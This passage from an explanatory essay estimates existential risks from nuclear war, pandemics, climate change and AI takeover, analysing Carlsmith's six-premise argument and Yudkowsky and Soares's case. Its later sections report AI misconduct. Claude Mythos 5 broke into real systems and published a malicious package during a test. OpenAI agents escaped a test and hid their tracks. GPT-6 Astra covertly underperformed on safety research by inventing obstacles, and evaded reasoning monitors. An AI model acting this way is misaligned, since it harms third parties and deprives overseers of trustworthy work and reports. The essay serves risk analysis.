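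The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 25 per cent chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5 to 10 per cent. If one person held all these median views, invasion scenarios would account for half of their 5 per cent (0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points), and the risk without an invasion would be about 3.3 per cent. The experts also thought governments could halve the risk by adopting six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders and national reviews of safeguards against accidental use. They gave each of these two only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted.

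There are fewer estimates for a large nuclear exchange. The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gave a 0.35 per cent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, most likely through an accident or a false alarm, and considered this similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. Their figure is higher than the 0.26 per cent a year implied by the experts' 5 per cent estimate for any nuclear war that kills 10 million people, but 2022 was a year of crisis.

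A cruder approach uses the experts' division of the risk, which they spread fairly evenly among five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The United States and Russia hold about nine tenths of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. The probability that a nuclear war becomes a large exchange is about 20 per cent if only a war between Russia and NATO would escalate that far, and about 40 per cent if a war between China and the United States would too.

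### The dispute over nuclear winter

Soot in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out with the rain within days or weeks. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years and block sunlight over the whole planet. Scientists named the resulting cold and darkness "nuclear winter" in the 1980s. They broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth severely, but disagree about how much would get there.

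How much a nuclear war would cool the climate depends on how much burnable material modern cities contain, whether separate fires merge into firestorms, and how high the smoke rises. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study commissioned by the US Congress, found large gaps in the evidence on all three. Old city fires are a poor guide because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. Estimates also depend on the assumed size of the war. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than present stockpiles, and some assumed that each side would fire everything it had. The National Academies committee considered it more likely that each side would fire about half, and proposed 2,000 warheads as the baseline for a large war between major powers.

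Jehn (2026) writes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* that estimates of how much cities would burn range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Most of the severe forecasts come from a group of university scientists around Alan Robock. Critics call the group's assumptions too pessimistic. Researchers at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, calculated much less soot and milder effects, but outside scientists can't reproduce their calculations because the data and code are not easily available.

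Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have divided along these lines since the 1980s. If a country's own attack would cause famine at home even without retaliation, its threat to strike first is less credible, and Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in rejecting this conclusion. Many of the university scientists hope their results will discourage strategies based on such threats. These motives are a reason to want independent replication, but they don't show which side is right about how well a city burns.

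Replication has been scarce. Many of the studies on crops, oceans and ultraviolet radiation reuse the same few climate simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a newer study in which researchers used a British climate model and found years of severe disruption after even a small regional war. This strengthens the case that soot would change the climate, but it doesn't settle how much soot the fires would produce. The National Academies committee did not choose between the two sides, and a United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

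### From famine to extinction

The best-known death tolls come from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia. Her team estimated the soot from six possible wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia, and ran the estimates through a climate model and then a crop model, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*. More than 5 billion people could die after the war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after the worst war between India and Pakistan. Food-importing countries in Africa and the Middle East would suffer most. Australia and New Zealand would do best, because most of the bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere and their wheat could tolerate the cold, according to Live Science's *'Nuclear winter' from a US-Russia conflict would wipe out 63%*.

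These totals are for a scenario in which international food trade stops completely and people adapt very little. Another study that Jehn cites assumes continued trade and rapid adaptation, and concludes that people could prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths by moving crops to warmer places, farming seaweed, building greenhouses and growing protein in industrial tanks. Jehn, who wrote with help from an organisation that works on such foods, acknowledges that nobody knows how governments would keep trade going after a nuclear war. Export bans began to spread even in the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock. The world stores enough food for roughly nine months, but the cold would be worst two to three years after the war.

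The estimates up to this point can be combined for a low and a high case:

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with 10 million dead this century | 5% | 23% |
| It becomes a large exchange | 20% | 40% |
| It causes a global famine | 10% | 100% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9% |

The 10 per cent in the third row is a placeholder, since some scientists would put zero there. The whole chain equals Ord's 1 in 1,000 only if the famine ends humanity's prospects every time in the low case and about once in 90 times in the high case.

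The studies of soot and crops don't estimate the probability that a nuclear war would cause extinction. If 63 per cent of today's population died, about 3 billion people would remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers direct extinction from nuclear war unlikely and is more concerned that the survivors would struggle to deal with any further threat. The chance of a nuclear war that kills billions this century can therefore be several per cent while the chance of extinction from such a war is hundreds of times smaller.

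### Natural pandemics

Pandemics are more likely than nuclear war to kill millions. In 2024 seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 22 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They started with the four such pandemics they counted in the past century, a rate that implies a 34 per cent chance per decade (1 − 0.96^10). They chose a lower figure partly because medicine has improved.

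To cause extinction, a disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. A disease that infected 99 per cent of humanity and killed 99 per cent of those infected would kill 98 per cent of all people, more than three times the share killed by the Black Death, but still leave over 160 million alive. To leave fewer than 10,000, both rates would have to exceed 99.9998 per cent. Remote islands and people with natural resistance make such rates very hard to reach.

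Pathogens also tend to run out of victims because, as Steinhardt explains, one that kills too many of its hosts has nowhere left to spread. The exceptions are pathogens that survive for a long time outside a host, or that live harmlessly in a common species and spill over into a rarer one. A study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites found that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. That may be an undercount. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks* pointed out that a plague that wiped out a species within a generation or two would leave practically no fossils.

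The closest human case to extinction by disease is the European conquest of the Americas. By one estimate, diseases the colonists brought killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, who had never been exposed to a set of diseases that had long circulated elsewhere. No comparably large group lives apart from the rest of humanity today, so a natural pandemic could hardly repeat this on a world scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction.

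### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Samotsvety's forecasters gave biological weapons a 2.2 per cent chance of killing a million people in a single year within the decade, a tenth of their figure for natural pandemics. In Ord's estimates of existential risk, by contrast, engineered pandemics are more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. The two views are compatible because natural outbreaks are common but have no tendency to kill everyone, whereas deliberate attacks are rare but could be designed to do the greatest possible harm.

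Few people would want to start a pandemic that killed everyone. The usual example of a group that did is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make a weapon from anthrax and killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s, though even Aum meant to spare its own several thousand members. States have had far greater means, and several ran large biological weapons programmes, but they would want their own populations to survive. An engineered pandemic could also begin by accident.

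Published estimates of the extinction risk from pandemics disagree widely. A 2017 assessment called it "extremely low" without ruling it out, while Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30. Part of the gap arises because Ord's figure also includes outcomes other than extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes work on how engineered outbreaks might bring down civilisation without infecting everyone, for instance if the people who run food, water and power supplies are dead or afraid to go to work. He finds extinction most plausible when several pathogens strike together or a pandemic coincides with other disasters, but thinks the risk cannot be given a robust probability.

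In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, as The Sociable reports. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause extinction and pandemics a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. His ranking matches Ord's, even though it assumes a determined attacker.

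Mirror life is a newer concern. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and microscopic predators recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to detect or digest it. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria. They thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, posing a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

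If they are right, a mirror bacterium could live in the environment and infect many species, so it would not die out when human hosts became scarce. Remote communities might escape infection for a while but still lose their crops and animals. But nobody had made a mirror bacterium when the group gave its warning, and one can't evolve from existing life as a new influenza does. The probability therefore depends mainly on whether scientists and governments keep to a halt on making one, which is very hard to estimate.

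### Climate change

Climate change will probably kill more people than it does now, with the deaths spread over decades. One of the Samotsvety forecasters cites a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050. The group gave climate change a 2.5 per cent chance of directly killing more than a million people in any year of the coming decade.

Extinction would require far more warming than scientists now consider likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4 °C. It has narrowed this range over time, making the most extreme outcomes less likely. Warming also takes decades, giving people time to move and change what they grow. Ord and MacAskill both concluded that the direct risk of extinction from warming is very low. A 2018 review found growing scepticism that the loss of species threatens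 humanity's existence, and argued that civilisation would survive anything short of unlikely extremes, such as the loss of 90 per cent of biodiversity.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues replied that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". For example, one model predicts that low clouds over the oceans would break up if carbon dioxide reached about 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level, adding another 8 °C of warming. The scientists who built it stress how uncertain the result is. Thawing permafrost might also release methane and cause further warming. Kemp and colleagues are right that a low estimate is less reassuring if few people have studied the extremes. That is a good argument for research, but it doesn't show that the probability of extinction is high.

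They also argue that climate change makes other disasters more likely or more deadly. Some past disasters support this. Steinhardt describes the leading theory of the Black Death, in which climate changes in Asia drove infected rodents towards people, while famines in a colder Europe weakened the population. Bad weather also started many of the great famines, and bad government made them worse. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions in India. Today the corresponding dangers are failed harvests, mass migration and conflict between nuclear powers.

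The indirect effect of climate change on existential risk could easily exceed its direct effect. If climate change increased all of humanity's other risks by only 1 per cent of their size, it would account for about a 1 in 600 chance of existential catastrophe on Ord's figures, more than the 1 in 1,000 he gives it in his table. Nobody has measured the real percentage. Estimators can't simply add this indirect risk to the total, because they already count a war that drought helped to start as a war.

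### Whether a few survivors are enough

Wars, plagues and famines would have to kill people in every environment where humans live, including islands, deserts and the Arctic, and leave any remaining groups unable to feed themselves or have children. Sceptics conclude that these hazards can hardly cause extinction, because a few thousand survivors would be enough to start again. If 10,000 people survived and their numbers grew by only 0.1 per cent a year, the population would return to 8 billion after

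ln(8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln(1.001) ≈ 13,600 years

This period is longer than farming has existed, but very short compared with the time the Earth will remain habitable. At Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' likely upper limit on natural risk, 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have an 85 per cent chance of lasting that long. But that estimate is for a species spread over much of the world, and a single group of 10,000 would be far more vulnerable to a local drought or epidemic.

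The usual reply is that humanity could survive without recovering. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent collapse is an existential catastrophe even if people live on for a million years. For this reason, a commenter on *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks* rates the existential risk from natural pandemics higher than the extinction risk, though still small compared with the risk from artificial diseases.

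History provides little evidence about recovery from losses this large. Europe recovered from the Black Death, but most of its people had survived. Steinhardt lists a 97 per cent fall in the human population around the time of the Toba eruption, which would be a strong precedent for recovery, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes such a near-extinction unlikely. The peoples of the Americas did not rebuild their former states after the epidemics, but outsiders were also conquering them, which would not happen to the survivors of a global collapse.

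Earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, and the climate might be less stable than it was for the first farmers. But survivors would have refined metal in the ruins of cities, domesticated crops, perhaps some books, and the knowledge that machines and medicines are possible. If one attempt at rebuilding failed, their descendants could try again, so a permanent failure would require an obstacle that lasted many thousands of years.

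Even a modest chance that humanity never recovers matters if the catastrophe itself is likely. In the high case for nuclear war, the chance of global famine is 9 per cent. If the chance of never recovering from that famine were 1 in 10, the existential risk would be 0.9 per cent, nine times Ord's estimate. If it were 1 in 1,000, the existential risk would be about 1 in 11,000.

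## AI takeover estimated step by step

A few thousand survivors of a nuclear war or a plague might rebuild over many thousands of years, because fallout and viruses would not deliberately stop them. A misaligned AI, one pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, might deliberately prevent recovery. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI in conflict with people could search for survivors, or keep the land and energy they would need to recover. This helps explain why AI is the largest contributor to most high estimates of total existential risk, including Ord's.

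AI could also cause a catastrophe without such a conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misalignment from misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, such as a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the economy. In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated only the risk from misaligned AI that seeks power.

### Carlsmith's six premises

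A common argument for worrying about AI is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans will have a great deal of say in how they build AI.

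Carlsmith therefore broke the argument into six premises about "APS" systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, and they are strategically aware, meaning that they understand what they could gain from power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

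| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
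| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first value on forecasts that he and his colleagues had made. For the second, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs, but acknowledged that collections of specialised systems might do the same work.

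The third premise requires both that a safe AI be much harder to build and that a dangerous one look good enough to deploy. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power. But developers need only an AI that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, which they can partly control, and that may be much easier. A dangerous AI could look good enough to deploy by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed and could fool testers who were watching for deception. Or a company could deploy it knowing the danger, because it was profitable or a competitor was about to release something similar.

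The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less than the $16 trillion that one estimate gives for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone. Carlsmith's main doubts about this premise were that smaller failures would probably have warned people first, that the systems might be too limited to do so much damage, and that developers and others would have strong incentives to prevent mistakes on that scale. Premise 5 is a much bigger step, because to take control of the world, AI systems would need computing power, money, factories and human labour, and would have to get them despite opposition from people and perhaps other AIs. But a world that had already let the damage go so far would be poorly placed to stop them. The last premise could be false if AIs that took over created a good future without us, for instance because all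 sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same values. Carlsmith saw little reason to expect that.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new values for the six premises in the note announcing this.

A product of six uncertain numbers is very sensitive to all of them. Taking 15 percentage points off each of Carlsmith's values gives

0.50 × 0.65 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.8 per cent

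and adding 25 points to each, with a ceiling of 99, gives

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.99 = 34 per cent

Informed people do differ by this much. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, expected advanced AI to take longer, so he put premise 1 at 30 per cent. He also thought it might be easy to select for systems that don't seek power, and put premise 3 at 15. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about three other premises, and arrived at 0.4 per cent overall. Carlsmith's own high and low values gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and the 2022 revision is hardly larger than that.

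### Disaster as the default

Another reviewer was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation co-founded by Yudkowsky that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that number "much too low". In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI better than humans at almost every mental task, with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

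Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without knowing the path of a single molecule. They think that nearly all paths lead to disaster, and that anyone who expects survival therefore has to explain what will go right.

Their first premise is that developers grow AIs instead of designing them. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue. Second, training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, but these may not be the goals its trainers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Third, hardly any of the strange goals an AI might acquire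 would require living, free people, while more energy and matter would help it achieve nearly all of them. Fourth, a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, even though nobody can say how, just as a strong chess program will beat an amateur with moves nobody can predict. Finally, people get only one attempt, because engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that could.

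For things to go well, somebody must work out how to give an AI specific goals, choose the right ones, and make them last as the AI becomes more intelligent, all on the first attempt. Every other developer must do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is so unlikely that they call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

Their claim is conditional, so it does not by itself give a probability for the century. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of the argument but thinks governments have a 30 per cent chance of preventing anyone from building a superintelligence should put the risk at 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67 per cent.

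Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it assumes a sudden jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful AI without arguing for it. If capabilities rise gradually, engineers can learn from systems that are almost dangerous and use AIs they already trust to monitor slightly stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that there must still be a first system able to take over, and that an AI might behave differently once it detected that it could. That is a real difficulty, but after a gradual rise developers would face it knowing much more than they do now.

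MacAskill, in his review, criticized the comparison with evolution because AI developers can, to some degree, choose what their systems experience, test them in artificial situations, look inside them and retrain the ones that go wrong, while evolution could do none of this. Carlsmith makes a similar point about control over the process, though he still finds the comparison sobering. MacAskill also argued, much as a LessWrong commenter had in 2009, that a cautious AI might prefer a safe, modest share of what it wants to risking war with humanity.

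The third premise has attracted more technical criticism. Several researchers, including Soares with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in 2015, have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals will seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to such theorems and argues that they also arise for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her list of gaps with an earlier assumption, that superhuman AIs will be "goal-directed". An AI that only loosely pursued its goals would have less reason to take over the world to achieve them.

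These replies do not show that superintelligence would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody has a method known to work on an AI stronger than its makers. That is a good reason to expect a high risk, but near-certainty needs much stronger support. To get a 95 per cent risk from Carlsmith's six premises, someone would have to assign them an average probability of more than 99 per cent.

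### The dispute over multiplying steps

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the way he thinks people persuade themselves that an event is unlikely. They divide the event into many stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply. Since few people like to say 99 per cent, every extra stage lowers the answer, whether or not it adds any real doubt. Ten trivial stages at 99 per cent each give a total of about 90 per cent, and six at 80 per cent give about 26 per cent.

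Carlsmith acknowledged this bias and two others. One is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, people might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. His 5 per cent is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would have added a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

The remaining bias is harder to correct. Each probability should assume that all the earlier premises have turned out true, and people find it hard to imagine this fully. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that aligning AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 have these values:

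| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 70% | 90% | 70% | 44.1% |
| Alignment is easy | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 40% | 22.3% |

The averages for the individual premises equal Carlsmith's values, and multiplying them gives 10.4 per cent. The correct figure is 22.3 per cent, because if premise 3 is true, alignment is probably hard, which makes premises 4 and 5 more likely. With the other three premises unchanged, the overall estimate would be 11 per cent instead of 5. Carlsmith meant his values to account for this already, but outsiders cannot tell how well he succeeded.

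The opposite method, which lists what must go right for humanity to survive, has the same faults in reverse. If survival requires five independent things to go right, and each has an even chance, humanity has only a 3 per cent chance of surviving. People may be as reluctant to give a good outcome a 95 per cent chance as a bad one. The list also leaves out ways of surviving that its author didn't think of, just as a list of steps to disaster leaves out other disasters. Successes can also be correlated, because a world that coordinates well enough to test its AIs thoroughly will probably coordinate well enough to delay a dangerous one.

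As Carlsmith notes, using fewer steps can also mislead, because a single guess can hide the fact that several things must all happen. He tried a version with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding disaster and again got about a 95 per cent chance of survival. By then he had grown used to the longer version, and he did not think the exercise removed much bias.

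Carlsmith's argument leads to disaster only if every premise is true, so one lucky break is enough to prevent it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that survival depends on meeting every requirement. Which is closer to the truth depends on what happens after a near miss. If people respond to a failed takeover by fixing the problem, one lucky break may be enough. If they keep building stronger systems, they will need another each time. The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related criticism in his review of Carlsmith's report. He argued that it should estimate whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe has become very unlikely, rather than whether humanity avoids one. Carlsmith's calculation would count a world full of misaligned AIs as a success if they had not yet taken over in 2070.

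The two methods must agree if done correctly, because the probability of disaster and the probability of survival add up to 1. Anyone can therefore check their estimate by using both methods. A person who gets a 5 per cent risk from a list of steps and a 97 per cent risk from a list of requirements has made a mistake in at least one of the two estimates.

### Shorter timelines

Carlsmith's premise 1 covers the period to 2070. The best-known recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but those dates have changed a lot. The forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself explosively in 2027. In December 2025 the group's new model gave dates about four years later, with an AI able to replace human programmers in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, as the Japanese technology editor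 一色 (2026) explains in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. A few months later the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own median estimate for the automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the forecasters had moved the dates slightly earlier again and felt somewhat more confident in them, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

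The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast for the superhuman researcher, and he gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

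Their main new evidence was a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining internal data, reports the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the extra speed now came from AI doing some of the research. AI alone would then make progress

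1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

as fast as it used to be. The forecasters' model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to so large a speed-up by November.

METR acknowledged that the 80 per cent is a subjective guess. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and the public version of the study omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in computing power can't explain the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If developers do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

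This disagreement hardly matters for a deadline of 2070. Part of premise 1 may already be true, because Carlsmith counts hacking among the tasks that bring power. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has put its model GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest cybersecurity category, "Critical". Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. Premise 2 looks nearly as likely to be true. Bensinger (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that investors' confidence in AI now rests largely on the promise of agents that work around the clock.

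If the first two premises are certain and the others keep their original values, the risk is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9 per cent

Shorter timelines and commercial demand can at most double Carlsmith's first estimate if the other premises stay the same. They don't show that an AI that does research would be misaligned or able to take over. But they may affect the later premises indirectly, since faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix problems. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but this is their judgement and not a result of the timeline models.

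### Break-ins and covert underperformance

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four took place during security tests in which Claude had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

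In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public repository that serves most users of the Python programming language. It needed an email address to register, and to get one it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service and registered. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

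Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that this was a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly.

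This is evidence mainly for premise 4, because a model did real, unintended harm in a situation its developers had not foreseen. It also supports premise 3, because Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The model's search for money and a phone number is a small example of the mechanism Carlsmith describes, in which an AI seeks resources because they help it achieve other goals.

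But the "something else" was the exercise the testers had set. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no cooperation between AIs and no attempt to hide what had happened. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, and the models were running without the safeguards that protect released products. One model gave up its attack when it realised its target was real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The lack of concealment may not be typical of the industry. According to Bensinger, OpenAI agents escaped from a secure test in July, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks.

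OpenAI's November report on its GPT-6 Astra model describes a subtler failure. When researchers used Astra for safety research, they noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. To measure this, they made two versions of each piece of code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in the capabilities version and about 10 per cent in the safety version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

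OpenAI then removed different groups of cases to see what was behind the gap:

| Cases left out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those with even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore seems to accompany Astra's poorer work, even when its output contains no stated decision to hold back. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. Some tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring, would make a cautious assistant hesitate, and OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to hinder safety research. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but has not found the cause.

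Soares read the result as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models, while an OpenAI employee who writes as roon thought that Astra was merely uncomfortable with some of the work. Mowshowitz quotes both in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Roon's innocent explanation may well be right, but the finding would still support premise 3, because the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during training without anyone intending it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The finding also bears on premise 5, because companies plan to use AI for much of the research that is supposed to keep later AIs under control. It isn't evidence of power-seeking, since quietly doing less than asked is very different from taking over a data centre.

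### Whether people correct the problem

Carlsmith's values for premises 4 and 5 depend partly on whether people learn from such incidents, and OpenAI did learn something from one in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved its security and monitoring, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. This may be the first public example of a leading company slowing down a model specifically over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large run under stricter rules on 28 August and released Astra the following week.

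A pause of weeks is much less than premise 5 might require, and Carlsmith gave reasons not to rely on warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions are still a problem. A company may also correct the failures it can see without fixing their cause. If trainers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable AIs would then produce fewer visible failures whether or not they were better aligned.

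According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a precondition for the danger is that some AIs know whether they are in training or in use. There are early signs of this, although Mythos 5 got it wrong, either by mistake or deliberately. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and in some tests was better at getting past the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

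None of this determines the remaining values. Someone who takes the first two premises as certain, and thinks the behaviour of the 2026 models raises premise 3 from 40 to 60 per cent, would estimate the risk at about 15 per cent. If the same person took OpenAI's pause as a sign that people will react in time, and lowered premise 5 from 40 to 25 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 9 per cent.

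## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Carlsmith and his reviewers examined the same argument, but their overall risk estimates differed by a factor of more than ten. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether a long debate could narrow such gaps. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and offered them money for persuading one another.

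The institute recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting tournaments. They had earned the label in a 2015 study or had done best in the company's later contests. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Of the 14 experts in biological risk, eight were graduate students and one was a professor.

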